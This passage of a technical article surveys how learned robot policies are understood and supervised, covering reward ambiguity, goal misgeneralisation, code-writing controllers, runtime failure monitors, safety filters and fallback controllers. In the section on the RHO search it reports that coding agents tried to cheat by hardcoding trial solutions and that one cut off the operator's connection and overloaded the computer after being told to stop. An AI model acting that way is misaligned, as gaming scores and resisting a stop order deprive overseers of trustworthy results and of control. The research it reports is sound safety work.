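But the argument is about goals, and a reward found by search may not state the goal, so the argument applies better to the fitness function. The passenger's prediction in the airport example also assumes that the friend is a competent driver who really intends to go there. A reader of reward code can't assume either about a trained policy. Michaud and colleagues accept part of this objection, since they still want people to examine policies for faults caused by imperfect training.

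### One reward, many policies

Very different policies can earn almost the same return. In the Isaac Gym reward for the Shadow hand, the penalty for violent movement is 0.0002 times the sum of 20 squared action values. If each value lies between −1 and 1, the penalty is at most 0.004 points a step. Reaching a target earns 250 points, so one extra target every 62,500 steps would offset the largest possible penalty. The penalty shows that the designer wanted gentle movement, but training could easily produce violent movement.

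Training can also produce a policy far worse than the best one. Booth and colleagues found in the food-and-water world that the same reward can work far better with one learning algorithm than with another, and nobody could predict that difference from the reward alone.

Some deployed networks never train on the reward. A team may use the reward to train a teacher network that receives the simulator's exact measurements, then train a student network to copy the teacher's actions using only what the real robot's sensors can provide. *Visual Dexterity* describes a controller trained this way. The copying can introduce behaviour that neither the teacher nor the reward favoured. Suppose the teacher turns the robot's wrist 30 degrees left for heavy objects and 30 degrees right for light ones, but the student has no information about weight. If both kinds of object are equally common and the student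 minimises its squared error, it learns not to turn the wrist at all.

Finally, the physical robot differs from the simulated one. DrEureka varies the simulated physics during training for this reason, but reward code does not specify physical conditions such as the friction of a particular table.

### Learning the wrong cue

A policy can earn full reward in training by following a cue that only happens to accompany the goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. For example, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must get past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. The reward was simple and correct, but getting the coin and going right had earned the same amount in training, so even someone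 who understood the reward perfectly could not have known from it which of the two the network had learned.

Robot networks appear to make similar mistakes. In *GaP*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested two vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Both had learned from demonstrations in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. The robot had to find a named grocery item and put it in a basket. Each figure comes from 100 attempts.

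| Change from the original arrangement | π0.5 | MolmoAct2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 97% |
| Each object moves within a 20 cm square | 78% | 90% |
| The item and the basket swap places | 15% | 26% |
| The item and another item swap places | 20% | 10% |

Moving the objects a little did much less harm than swapping them, as we would expect if the networks had learned where to reach more than which object to reach for. In another test, a separate program moved the wrist camera over the correct object, then handed control to the network. Success on the last row rose to 50% for π0.5 and 39% for MolmoAct2, which fits the same explanation. However, the program lowered success in the original arrangement to 85% and 70%. These networks learned without a reward function, so the results concern neural policies in general.

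A reward network can also contain a false cue. Michaud and colleagues studied a grid-world reward network whose output was close to 1 whenever no goal was visible. They point out that if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, this reward would encourage the agent to go to that object. Testing the reward network can reveal such a cue, whereas testing CoinRun's reward would reveal nothing wrong.

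### What a clearer reward would explain

To tell whether the reward or the network is responsible for a puzzling behaviour, a reader can ask whether it would still be puzzling if the reward were short and correct. Suppose the cabinet robot has a poor grip on the handle. The reward is a likely explanation, because opening the drawer earns hundreds of times more than holding the handle well. A clearer reward, with terms of similar size, would make the intended behaviour easier to see. In CoinRun the reward is already clear, and the behaviour is puzzling entirely because of the network.

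Reading a reward function may be more useful for predicting failure than success. Some of Cheng and colleagues' reward programs could never reward an agent for completing its task, and the agents trained with them almost always failed. But another program that looked just as unpromising produced one of the team's best agents, so predictions of failure can also be wrong.

### Copying a network into a decision tree

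Because the reward function leaves much of the policy's behavior undetermined, researchers have also tried to make the policy itself easier to understand. One approach is policy distillation, which trains a simpler model to imitate the policy. The simpler model can be a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the pole leaning more than two degrees to the right?", that ends in an action.

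*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presented an influential method called VIPER. VIPER records what the network does and fits a decision tree to the recordings. It then lets the tree control the system, adds what the network would have done in the states the tree reached to the examples, and fits a new tree. The added examples are necessary because a tree that makes a small mistake can reach states that the network never visits. VIPER also gives more weight to states where a wrong action would lose a lot of return. For a version of the video game Pong, it produced a tree whose robustness the researchers could prove. They also proved that a tree for a toy version of Pong never loses and that a tree for balancing a pole is stable.

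These tasks have few measurements and few possible actions. A robot hand, by contrast, needs 20 joint commands at once, and each end point of an ordinary decision tree gives one fixed set of commands. A tree ten questions deep can have 1,024 end points, or 20,480 command values. A person could follow the ten questions behind any one movement but would struggle to understand the whole tree. Trees are also poorly suited to camera images, because the brightness of a single pixel means very little.

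The tree describes the robot's policy exactly if the team deploys it, but if the team deploys the network and uses the tree only as an explanation, the two will sometimes choose different actions. At twelve actions a second, a tree that matches the network on 99% of actions differs from it about once every eight seconds.

### Looking inside the network

Other methods examine the network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it runs. In probing, a researcher trains a simple model to predict something from the activations, such as whether the gripper is holding an object. If the predictions are accurate, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. To find out, the researcher has to change the activations and see whether the robot moves differently.

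A sparse autoencoder can find features without a person naming them in advance. It is a second network that approximates a list of activations x as

x ≈ b + f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + …

where b is a fixed offset, each d is a fixed pattern of activations and each f is the strength of that pattern at the moment. Training minimises the error of the approximation plus a penalty on the total of the strengths, so most of them are zero at any one time. A researcher then looks at the situations in which one pattern is strong and tries to name it. The name is a guess, like a comment in reward code, and can be wrong in the same way.

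In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) tested whether such features affect a robot's movement. They looked for directions in two models' activations that were associated with ideas such as speed and direction of motion. Strengthening these during operation changed how a robot moved, both in LIBERO and on a physical arm. This is better evidence than probing alone because it shows that the features can influence the robot. It doesn't show when the network would use them without intervention, so a person still couldn't predict whether the arm will slow down near someone's hand. Some failure alarms also use a policy's activations, but they can work without anyone interpreting those activations.

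### Inferring a reward from behaviour

A researcher can also watch the trained robot and infer a reward function that would explain its behaviour. This is called inverse reinforcement learning, and it is the subject of Ng and Russell's paper. The main difficulty is that many reward functions explain the same behaviour.

Suppose a robot always moves a block onto a target and leaves it there. Each step that ends with the block on target earns *a* points, and any other step earns *b* points. The robot's behaviour is optimal whenever *a* is at least as large as *b*, so rewards of 1 and 0 explain it, and so do 0 and −1. Rewards of 0 and 0 also explain it, because every behaviour is then optimal. Ng and Russell dealt with this by preferring small rewards under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. These preferences are reasonable, but the behaviour does not confirm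 them.

In CoinRun's training levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end explain the training episodes equally well. Telling them apart requires a level with the coin elsewhere, not more recordings of the same levels. The basic method of inferring a reward from behavior also assumes that the robot behaves optimally. If training stopped too early, the inferred reward may make the robot's mistakes look intended.

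### Controllers written as code

Language models can also write the controller itself, which removes the need for reward training and sometimes for a neural network. What a person learns from this code applies directly to the robot. A limit in the controller still applies when the robot runs, unlike a penalty in a reward function, which is used only during training.

In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026), the coding agent Claude Code writes a Python controller for a simulated arm. After each attempt, the agent receives images, a log of the phases the arm went through and the current code. Before rewriting the code, it must identify the main failure, decide whether vision, control logic or settings caused it, and choose the most useful change. Separate code limits every movement command to a fixed range and stops the arm if the controller crashes.

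The agent needed three calls to the language model to lift a cube and two to put a can in a bin. Kumar reports 100% success on both tasks, based on 4 repeat attempts for the cube and 20 for the can. With 95% confidence, the true rates could be as low as 47% for the cube and 86% for the can.

The first controller for the can searched for a silver object and found none, because the simulator draws the can in red. The second averaged the positions of all red pixels, so a red marker in the bin shifted its estimate away from the can. The final version treats the largest connected red area as the can. This is a shortcut, like the ones the LIBERO networks seem to have learned, but anyone who reads this code can predict that a larger red object would send the arm to the wrong place.

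Stacking one cube on another was harder. Although the code was readable and the agent had written it, the agent revised the controller six times without success before it found the fault in the vision code. That code was placing objects 5 to 8 centimetres from their true positions, partly because of a wrong sign, and the task allows an error of about 2 centimetres.

After 20 versions, the success rate was 91%. In the remaining failures, the gripper's fingers touched the lower cube and pushed it away. The agent recognised this from the images but did not find a way to avoid it. A person would have had trouble foreseeing the contact from the code, because the contact depends on the gripper's shape and how it holds the cube. When Kumar used OpenAI's Codex instead of Claude Code, Codex solved none of the three tasks.

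### Searching for whole programs

Larger searches can produce more capable controllers. In *RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent revised a folder of Python files containing routines for individual tasks and shared functions for seeing, grasping and moving. It could edit several files in each revision and try them in a simulator. The search kept a new version if it earned more reward than its parent on a small sample of trials, and retained versions that were the best at some trial even if they were poor at others. Over 200 generations, which took 79 hours and cost $2,821, it kept 87 versions. The final program runs without a language model.

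The table compares it with CaP-Agent0, an earlier system in which a language model corrects the program while the robot works, using up to 66 calls per attempt. Each figure is the number of successes in 100 attempts.

| Task | RHO | CaP-Agent0 |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 98 | 97 |
| Stack cubes | 98 | 98 |
| Restack cubes | 54 | 89 |
| Fit a nut onto a peg | 1 | 0 |
| Wipe up a spill | 100 | 100 |
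| Lift an object with two arms | 53 | 74 |
| Hand an object from one arm to the other | 86 | 20 |
| **Average** | 70.0 | 68.3 |

RHO's lead comes entirely from the handover task. On the other six tasks, CaP-Agent0 averages 76 and RHO 67. But CaP-Agent0's overall average falls to 24 when it can write its program only once, so the search replaced much of the correction that CaP-Agent0 needs during operation.

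*RoboArchitect* (2026), which describes another system that improves control code from recorded attempts, warns that such code can overfit to those attempts. RHO shows little sign of this on these seven tasks. Its search used 70 of the 700 trials, and the chosen program solved 49 of those 70, matching its overall success rate of 70%. RHO did less well when the tasks changed more. On LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with altered object positions and instructions, a second RHO program succeeded in 45% of attempts, compared with 13% for π0.5. However, Elmaaroufi and colleagues report only 12.2% on their project page for the part in which objects swap places.

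The agents also tried to cheat by writing fixed solutions for individual trials. In one early run, an agent cut off the operator's remote connection and overloaded the computer after being told to stop. Elmaaroufi and colleagues responded by isolating the agents from the scoring code. Fixed solutions are easy to recognise in source code, but it is hard to tell by inspecting a network whether it has memorised its training scenes.

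### Graphs of named skills

Chen and colleagues' system, Graph-as-Policy, gives the program a stricter structure. A controller is a graph whose nodes are skills, such as finding an object, planning a grasp or moving the arm. Links carry results from one node to the next or choose a branch, for instance after a failed grasp. Several language-model agents assemble the graph from a library of 51 skills, and a checker confirms that each node's output fits the next node's input. The agents then test the graph in simulation and revise it. The system rejects any revision that lowers the success rate or slows the robot on 100 new examples.

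In a popcorn-making task, the robot has to turn on a stove, move a pan onto it and turn the stove off again. The first graph succeeded in 33% of simulated attempts. The agents replaced the skill that planned the grasp, told the vision model to look for the pan's handle, and adjusted where the robot put the pan down. Success rose to 94% in simulation, and a physical robot succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts. A person can find each change in a particular node of the graph. The two failures on the physical robot were similarly easy to locate. The software failed to find joint angles for a straight movement in one attempt, and small position errors added up to a missed grasp in the other.

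The physical robot also placed the right grocery item in a basket in all 25 attempts. It was less reliable over long sequences, completing 93% of individual cable insertions but filling seven sockets in order in only six of ten attempts. In a simulated crate-washing task, Graph-as-Policy succeeded in 143 of 150 attempts, compared with 148 for an expert-written graph. Chen and colleagues say their system has not yet reached industrial reliability or speed. The system also requires 3D models of the objects and the range of positions they may appear in, so its results are not directly comparable with those of the neural networks.

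*减少对海量训练数据和人工编程的依赖，AI智能体让机器人快速掌握新技能* (张, 2026), a report for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a further test in which a robot wiped ink off a metal rod with a sponge. OpenAI's model Astra built a simulation from a video in under an hour, and the agents wrote and refined the controller in it. In one trial, the robot knocked the rod over because the system had misjudged its weight. The team gave the AI a video of the failure, and it revised both the simulation and the controller. Anyone reviewing such a change has to check the simulation as well as the controller, since a wrong weight in the simulation could make a faulty controller look safe.

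The same article reports that Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting robots, uses the approach to analyse sorting data and update its robots' behaviour. In tests, each robot sorted over 15,000 more parcels a year, and the update now runs on about 30% of the company's American fleet.

### Are long programs any easier to understand?

Ken Goldberg, who leads the Berkeley work, says that engineers can interpret the generated programs to tune and verify them, according to Alto Adige's *Al via i programmi di IA per controllare i robot*. Elmaaroufi and colleagues call RHO's programs "highly interpretable and debuggable". Both claims are plausible, but the success rates reported with them do not measure how well people understand the code. Success rates do not measure understanding of reward code either, and experienced practitioners did poorly with even tiny examples of it.

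The difficulty can return, as it does in RHO's best program. The program rejects objects of implausible size, switches to a second detector when the first has low confidence, compares the two detectors' results, and accepts a grasp only if the arm can also lift the object from there. Each rule makes sense alone, but together they create many routes through the program, since five yes-or-no checks already allow 32 combinations. The search also found some of the thresholds by trial. As a result, a reader can trace a past attempt much more easily than predict the next one.

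Structure could help, but the evidence on how it affects success rates is mixed. When Elmaaroufi and colleagues started the search from a nearly empty file, the agent put everything into one huge function, and success fell from 70% to 64%, so the more orderly program also performed better. But when they required a small language model to write a finite-state machine, a format in which the robot is always in one of a few named stages, its success rate was 18%, compared with 35% when it could write freely. In contrast, Chen and colleagues' success rate fell to zero without the graph, because the language model kept making mistakes in the low-level code. They also used a small model, so the difference may come from the ready-made skills and automatic checks that their graph provides.

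A program can also be short because its building blocks hide the difficult parts. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) notes that coding agents' success depends on how abstract these blocks are. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes tests in which none of twelve leading models matched the reliability of human-written programs in a single attempt. A line that calls a ready-made grasping skill is easy to read, but the reader has to trust the skill. In RHO and Graph-as-Policy, many of these skills are neural networks that recognise objects or propose grasps. The code shows when the robot uses a network's output and what it does if the output looks implausible, but not when the output will be wrong.

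RHO's search, like most reward searches, selects programs by performance alone. Elmaaroufi and colleagues suggest adding other measures, such as program size, which would at least discourage needless length. Size is a crude measure of clarity, though, and optimising for speed can cause other problems. For example, the Graph-as-Policy agents sometimes saved time by reusing an earlier camera result instead of looking again, which is risky if a person might move the object in the meantime. A reader can see the reuse in the graph but still has to recognise the risk.

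Most of these controllers slowly pick up and put down objects. Chen and colleagues list soft objects, fast forces and moving targets as future work, and Kumar acknowledges that methods trained on demonstrations do better when demonstrations are available. Trained networks remain the usual choice for spinning a pen or walking over rough ground. RoboArchitect combines the two approaches by writing code around a neural policy that it leaves unchanged. The code shows when the network takes control, but not how the network will then move the robot.

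## How can a robot be supervised when its policy is not understood?

A team can test a robot, watch it, limit its movements and stop it without knowing why its policy produces one action rather than another. But the team needs to know what situations the robot will encounter, how close it may come to people and what counts as a successful run.

### Testing before release

Scenario testing begins with a list of situations the robot has to handle, including awkward ones. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested a two-armed robot that folds towels. In some runs, a person pulled the towel out of place after the first fold. In others, the towel started crumpled next to a spatula that was not in the training data, and the robot usually failed.

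Simulators make it easy to change conditions further. In *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to do a front flip under randomly varied conditions. The flip succeeded in every run at the normal level of variation, in 86% of runs at twice that level and in 15% at four times that level. Testing only at the normal level would have made the flip look completely reliable.

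The number of successes limits what a test can prove. If a robot completes n independent attempts without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is the value of p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a robot completes n attempts without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n for large n. A robot with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing them all. Lowering the limit to 1% therefore takes about 300 attempts without a failure. A single failure in 300 attempts raises the limit to about 1.6%.

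These limits hold only if the attempts resemble the robot's future work. Three hundred runs with one mug on one table are evidence only about that mug and table. If the team divides 300 attempts equally among ten scenarios and all succeed, the limit on the failure rate for each scenario is 9.5%. A simulator can run 30,000 attempts and, if all succeed, lower the limit to 0.01%, but only for the simulated robot.

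Staged deployment extends the test into real work. The robot might start at low speed behind a barrier, then work near trained staff, and later near the public. The team expands the robot's use only after a set number of attempts without a serious failure. Ten robots that each make 100 attempts a day would need three days without a failure to bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to 0.1%. Even that may be too high for a large fleet, because 1,000 such robots failing at that rate would have 100 failures a day. Since all the robots run the same policy, one unfamiliar type of floor could also make many of them fail at once.

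### How a monitor scores each moment

The thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) argues that robots will inevitably meet conditions outside their training, however good their policies become. A robot may then stall or drift off course. A runtime monitor is meant to detect this early. It computes a score at every moment of a run and raises an alarm when the score is too high.

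Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, describe a monitor called FIPER, which uses two scores. One measures how unfamiliar the robot's current observation o is:

s(o) = ‖f(o) − g(o)‖

Here g is a neural network with fixed random weights, and f is a network trained to reproduce g's output on observations from successful runs. The outputs have no meaning of their own, but f has learned to match g only on observations like these, so a large difference between their outputs suggests that an observation is unfamiliar.

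FIPER's other score measures uncertainty in the choice of movement, for policies that can propose different movements for the same observation. The monitor draws a batch of proposals, sorts the predicted positions into bins and computes the entropy, −Σ p·ln p, where p is the share of proposals in each bin. The entropy is 0 if all the proposals fall in one bin and 2.3 if they spread evenly over ten. If half fall in a bin to the left of an obstacle and half in a bin to the right, the entropy is only 0.69, although the two movements are far apart.

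The monitor adds up each score over a short window and raises an alarm only if both sums are too high. This avoids some false alarms, because a policy can often cope with an unfamiliar scene.

*SAFE* (2025) presents a monitor, a small network that takes the activations from the policy's last layer and outputs a failure score. The network learns from runs labelled as successes or failures, so nobody has to work out what the activations mean. Collecting labelled runs takes a lot of work, though. The developers collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks on a physical robot arm, or 780 in total.

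A monitor can also check whether the robot's movements have the expected effect. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, trained a network on successful demonstrations to model what a camera should show four steps later, given the robot's commands. Their monitor scores how unlikely the actual view is under this model. A needle that slips from the gripper may look normal in any single image, but it does not move as expected given the commands.

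### Setting the alarm threshold

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the threshold using successful runs alone. In its simplest form, the team records the highest score in each of N successful runs and sorts these peaks from lowest to highest. The threshold is the peak at position

(N + 1)·(1 − α), rounded up

where α is the share of successful runs in which the team will accept a false alarm.

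Suppose nine successful runs have peaks of 2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 2.7, 3.0, 3.1, 3.3, 3.8 and 4.4. For an α of 20%, the position is 10·0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth peak, 3.8. If the next successful run is like the other nine, its peak is equally likely to fall into any of the ten gaps below, between and above their peaks. Two of those gaps lie above 3.8, so the chance of a false alarm is 20%. For an α of 10%, the threshold is 4.4. Nine runs are too few for an α of 5%, because the formula gives a position beyond the ninth peak.

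The smallest α possible with N runs is 1/(N + 1), so an α of 5% requires at least 19 runs. Huang and colleagues used 19 for each task, which made the threshold the highest of the 19 peaks. Römer and colleagues had only 10 successful runs for each of their physical tasks, so the smallest α they could use was about 9%, but their reported results are averages over settings from 10% down to 1%.

Even with enough runs, α is an average over all the sets of calibration runs the team might have collected, so a particular threshold can cause false alarms more often. A threshold set at the highest of 19 peaks has a 5% chance of causing false alarms in more than 14.6% of future successful runs. The calculation is the same as for a robot that has completed 19 attempts without a failure.

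Scores often rise and fall with the stage of the task, so SAFE and FAIL-Detect, the monitor developed by Xu and colleagues, use a threshold that changes over time. At each moment, the threshold is the average score of successful runs at that point plus a margin. Conformal prediction again supplies the margin.

The guarantee requires the robot's future successful runs to be statistically like the calibration runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists reasons why this condition fails in practice, such as worn hardware, drifting sensors and operators who change how they work. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) describes the error level of its own monitor as approximate because the threshold omits the small-sample correction (the "+ 1" in the formula above). The guarantee also covers only false alarms. Römer and colleagues point out that a similar guarantee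 for missed failures would require examples of failures.

### How well recent monitors work

Two of the groups report detection and false-alarm rates directly. Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two physical ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. Huang and colleagues tested their monitor on four surgical tasks, two in simulation and two on a physical da Vinci research robot. They also used a small, general-purpose vision-language model to monitor the same runs.

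| Monitor | Failures detected | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| FIPER, conformal threshold | 72% | 16% |
| FIPER, more sensitive threshold without the guarantee | 91% | 35% |
| Surgical monitor, camera on the robot's wrist | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| Surgical monitor, fixed camera | 46.2% | 0% |
| Vision-language model, wrist camera | 17.8% | 16.2% |

FIPER's 16% false-alarm rate is higher than any rate Römer and colleagues targeted when setting its threshold, probably because their tests included objects and positions that the calibration runs did not.

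The surgical result is the best in the table, but it depends heavily on where the camera is, and it also depends on the kind of failure. Huang and colleagues caused 230 of the 320 failures, for instance by opening the gripper or blurring the image, and the wrist-camera monitor detected 98.7% of these. It detected 87.8% of the 90 failures that the policies produced on their own. There were no false alarms in the 40 successful runs across the two physical-robot tasks, which by the earlier formula limits the true false-alarm rate to about 7%.

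Xu and colleagues measure FAIL-Detect by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raise no alarm. Guessing gives 50%. On a physical robot that folded towels and cleaned up spills, they report about 74%. This figure takes the best of several scoring methods in each test, so a team that had to choose one beforehand should expect less. When they changed the towel but kept the old threshold, some versions flagged nearly every successful run. Recalibrating the threshold in the new setting helped, but someone has to collect successful runs there before the monitor is useful.

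SAFE is a failure monitor designed to work even on tasks it has never seen. In simulation, it gave a randomly chosen failed run on such a task a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one 78% of the time. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati et al., 2026) tested the same method under harder conditions, with clutter, new objects and reworded instructions. It reports F1 scores, which combine the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are correct. For one policy on a physical arm, SAFE scored 0.41, and an improved version that was also trained and calibrated on altered scenes and instructions scored 0.54. Both did worse than raising an alarm on every run, which would have scored 0.73. With a different policy, the improved version scored 0.81, just above the 0.77 for constant alarms.

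A late alarm may be of little use. The surgical monitor took 0.98 seconds on average to detect a failure after it began. Detection speed can also mislead. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that a monitor looks very fast if it raises an alarm at the start of every run.

These monitors were mostly used on robot arms whose policies had learned from human demonstrations. FIPER's score for unfamiliar observations should also work for policies trained on a reward, but its entropy score would not suit a policy that always proposes a single action. Römer and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work.

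### Limiting the commands

A monitor only raises an alarm, whereas a safety filter changes what the robot does. To build one, an engineer chooses a function h of the robot's state that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. For a robot that must stay at least half a metre from people,

h = distance to the nearest person − 0.5 m

The filter has to keep h from dropping below zero. It could do so by never letting h fall at all, but then the robot could never approach anyone. A control barrier function allows h to fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero:

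dh/dt ≥ −α·h

This α is a rate chosen by the engineer and has nothing to do with false alarms. To see why the condition works, consider how h·e^(αt) changes with time. Its derivative is e^(αt)·(dh/dt + α·h), which the condition keeps at zero or above. So h·e^(αt) never decreases, and

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt)

The right-hand side shrinks but never reaches zero, so a robot that starts outside the half-metre limit stays outside it.

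If the robot heads straight for a person who is standing still, dh/dt is minus the robot's speed v, and the condition becomes v ≤ α·h. With α at 2 per second, the robot may move at up to 2 m/s when it is 1.5 metres away, 0.5 m/s at 0.75 metres and not at all at 0.5 metres. The filter passes on any command within the limit and replaces any other with the closest permitted one. If the policy commands 1 m/s throughout, the filter has no effect at 1.5 metres and halves the speed at 0.75 metres. The filter works the same way whatever reward trained the policy and whether or not anyone can interpret it.

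The guarantee depends on assumptions about the rest of the system. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, the limit becomes v ≤ 2·h − 1.5. The robot must stop at 1.25 metres, and at 0.75 metres it must back away at 1 m/s, which it cannot do with a wall behind it. If the sensors overestimate the distance by 20 centimetres, the robot can come within 30 centimetres of the person.

The robot must also be able to brake hard enough to follow the limit, which from 1.5 metres requires slowing at 4 m/s². A robot that can manage only 1 m/s² needs two metres to stop from 2 m/s, so it would hit the person. Lowering α to 1 per second and capping the speed at 1 m/s would reduce the required braking to 1 m/s², but the robot would work more slowly.

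A robot's distance to a person is easy to write as a formula, but it is harder to write one for whether a stumbling humanoid can regain its balance, because that depends on every joint and on how each foot meets the ground. In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) consider hand-derived barrier functions effective for simple limits on movement but hard to scale to this problem.

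### Switching to a trusted controller

Another arrangement, the Simplex architecture, lets a complicated controller run the robot as long as a simpler, trusted one could still take over. At each step, a small program checks whether the trusted controller could bring the robot to safety if it took over one step later. If not, the program switches to the trusted controller immediately.

For a wheeled robot, the trusted controller can be the brakes. At 1 m/s, with braking of 2 m/s², the robot needs v²/(2·2) = 0.25 metres to stop. A delay of 0.1 seconds before the brakes engage adds 0.1 metres, so the program must switch to the brakes while at least 0.35 metres of clear floor remain. An engineer can verify the brakes and this rule without examining the policy.

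Cutting the power is often enough to stop a wheeled robot or an arm whose brakes engage when the current stops. But a standing humanoid needs its motors to stay upright, so without power it falls, possibly onto the person who pressed the stop button. Legged robots therefore need a fallback that keeps control of the body.

Feng and colleagues built such a system for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints. The fallback is a separate balancing policy, and a network trained in simulation estimates whether that policy could bring the robot to a stable standstill within three seconds. Ordinary training runs seldom reach states in which recovery is barely possible, so another policy pushes the simulated robot into unfamiliar states to supply more examples. During operation, the balancing policy takes over if the estimated prospects of recovery are poor or the state is unfamiliar despite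 the extra examples. They report that the monitor also worked on the physical robot without further training.

The brakes in the original wheeled example are simple enough to verify, but the balancing policy is another learned controller, which Feng and colleagues assume is more robust than the policies it backs up. A test of the switch should therefore include the fallback. *Standing Tall* (2025), a study of two-legged robots, does this by measuring the share of failing runs that the recovery controller saves. It reports this figure only for simulation, because the same fault is hard to repeat many times on hardware.

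A robot may need more than one fallback, since a humanoid in the middle of a flip cannot just stand still. Ju and colleagues trained an abort policy that tries to land on the feet and a protective-fall policy that shields the head and hands. At each step, one network estimates the chance that the robot will avoid a fall over the next moments if it continues the flip, and another estimates the same chance if it switches to the abort policy. The robot continues the flip while the first estimate is above 0.2. Otherwise, it aborts if the second estimate is above 0.87 and falls protectively if it is not. Ju and colleagues chose these thresholds so that at most 1% of stable runs would cause a false alarm. In simulations with four times the normal variation, the robot hit its head in 62% of runs with the flip policy alone, compared with 4% of runs with the protective-fall policy. They also tried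 the system on a physical humanoid, the LimX Oli, doing side flips.

They also tried replacing the switch with a single policy whose reward included penalties for damage. The switching system completed more flips and had less severe head impacts than this policy. But the fallback policies had rewards too. The abort policy, for example, was rewarded for keeping the body upright and both feet on the ground. A mistake in that reward could go unnoticed until the robot needed the policy, so fallback rewards deserve the same checks as any other.

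### What a human supervisor can do

People recognise problems that nobody anticipated, but they react slowly. If a supervisor takes one second to notice a problem and press a button, a robot moving at 2 m/s travels two metres in that time. A fall takes less than a second. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a fall predictor for humanoids that gives 410 milliseconds of warning, which is enough time for a protective policy to act, but not for a person. Supervisors are more useful for slower decisions, such as whether to continue after an alarm, call a technician or take a robot out of service. When they want to stop a robot quickly, the stop button can start a controlled fallback. In Ju and colleagues' system, an operator's request starts such a fallback, so the robot lands on its feet if it can.

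False alarms take up supervisors' time. Suppose a group of robots makes 1,000 attempts a day and 2% fail. At the error rates of the wrist-camera surgical monitor, supervisors would receive about 19 real alarms and 25 false ones. At those of FIPER's conformal threshold, they would receive about 14 real and 157 false. If each alarm takes two minutes to check, supervisors would spend about an hour and a half a day on alarms from the surgical monitor and nearly six hours on those from FIPER. When only one alarm in twelve is real, supervisors may start to dismiss alarms without looking, which is known as alarm fatigue. This can make a sensitive monitor less safe than one that misses more failures.

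A low false-alarm rate can also be misleading if it is measured per moment instead of per run. SafeFall's predictor wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of stable moments. If it checked the robot 50 times a second and a false alarm were equally likely at every check, a rate of 0.06% would mean almost two false alarms a minute. In practice, false alarms probably come in clusters, so there would be fewer interruptions. The number of false alarms per hour of work is a more useful measure for choosing a monitor.

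A supervisor who watches a very reliable robot for weeks without seeing a failure will find it hard to stay attentive. Occasional simulated failures can keep supervisors in practice and let the team measure how quickly they respond.

### Records for after an event

After an accident or a near miss, the team has to find out which part of the system caused it. The robot's log should contain the sensor readings, the policy's commands and the commands that reached the motors. If it omits either set of commands, nobody can tell whether a sudden movement came from the policy or from the safety filter. The log should also include the monitor's scores and thresholds, any switch to a fallback, and what the supervisor saw and did.

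The team also needs records that link the deployed policy to its origins. A cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the policy's file, identifies the exact version, because changing even one weight gives a different hash. The team can use the hash to look up the reward code, the simulator version, the training settings and random seed, the fitness function, and the search that produced the reward.

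Suppose a cabinet-opening robot breaks off a handle. The log shows that the commands came from the policy and that the sensors were working. The team uses the hash to find the reward code, where the term for opening the drawer far outweighs the terms for holding the handle properly. This imbalance is a plausible cause, but the code alone does not prove it. To test it, the team can retrain with a more balanced reward and run both policies from the recorded starting position. The search history may already contain a candidate with a better grip and nearly the same success rate. Without these records, the team would have to retrain without evidence of what caused the break.

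Logs of joint readings are small. Sixty numbers recorded 50 times a second, at four bytes each, come to about one gigabyte a day. Video takes far more space, so a robot might keep only the last few minutes and save them when an alarm sounds. Xu and colleagues suggest studying the period around each alarm to identify types of failure. The robot should also save some runs at random, because an alarm won't save video of failures that the monitor misses.

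### Faults that pass every layer

Some behaviour is unwanted but breaks no rule. The humanoid that threw its package instead of pushing it passed the success test nearly every time, and it could throw the package without coming near a person or losing its balance. A distance filter would not have stopped it, and a fall monitor would not have raised an alarm.

A monitor calibrated on successful runs can even make such behaviour seem normal. If the success test accepts throws, the calibration runs contain throws, and the monitor measures deviations from them. It might then raise an alarm when the robot pushes the package correctly. If the calibration runs contain only proper pushes, the same monitor could flag a throw. Similarly, a monitor built by Xu and colleagues flagged successful towel-folding runs, many of which were slow or jerky, and they suggest that such runs may deserve to count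 as failures.

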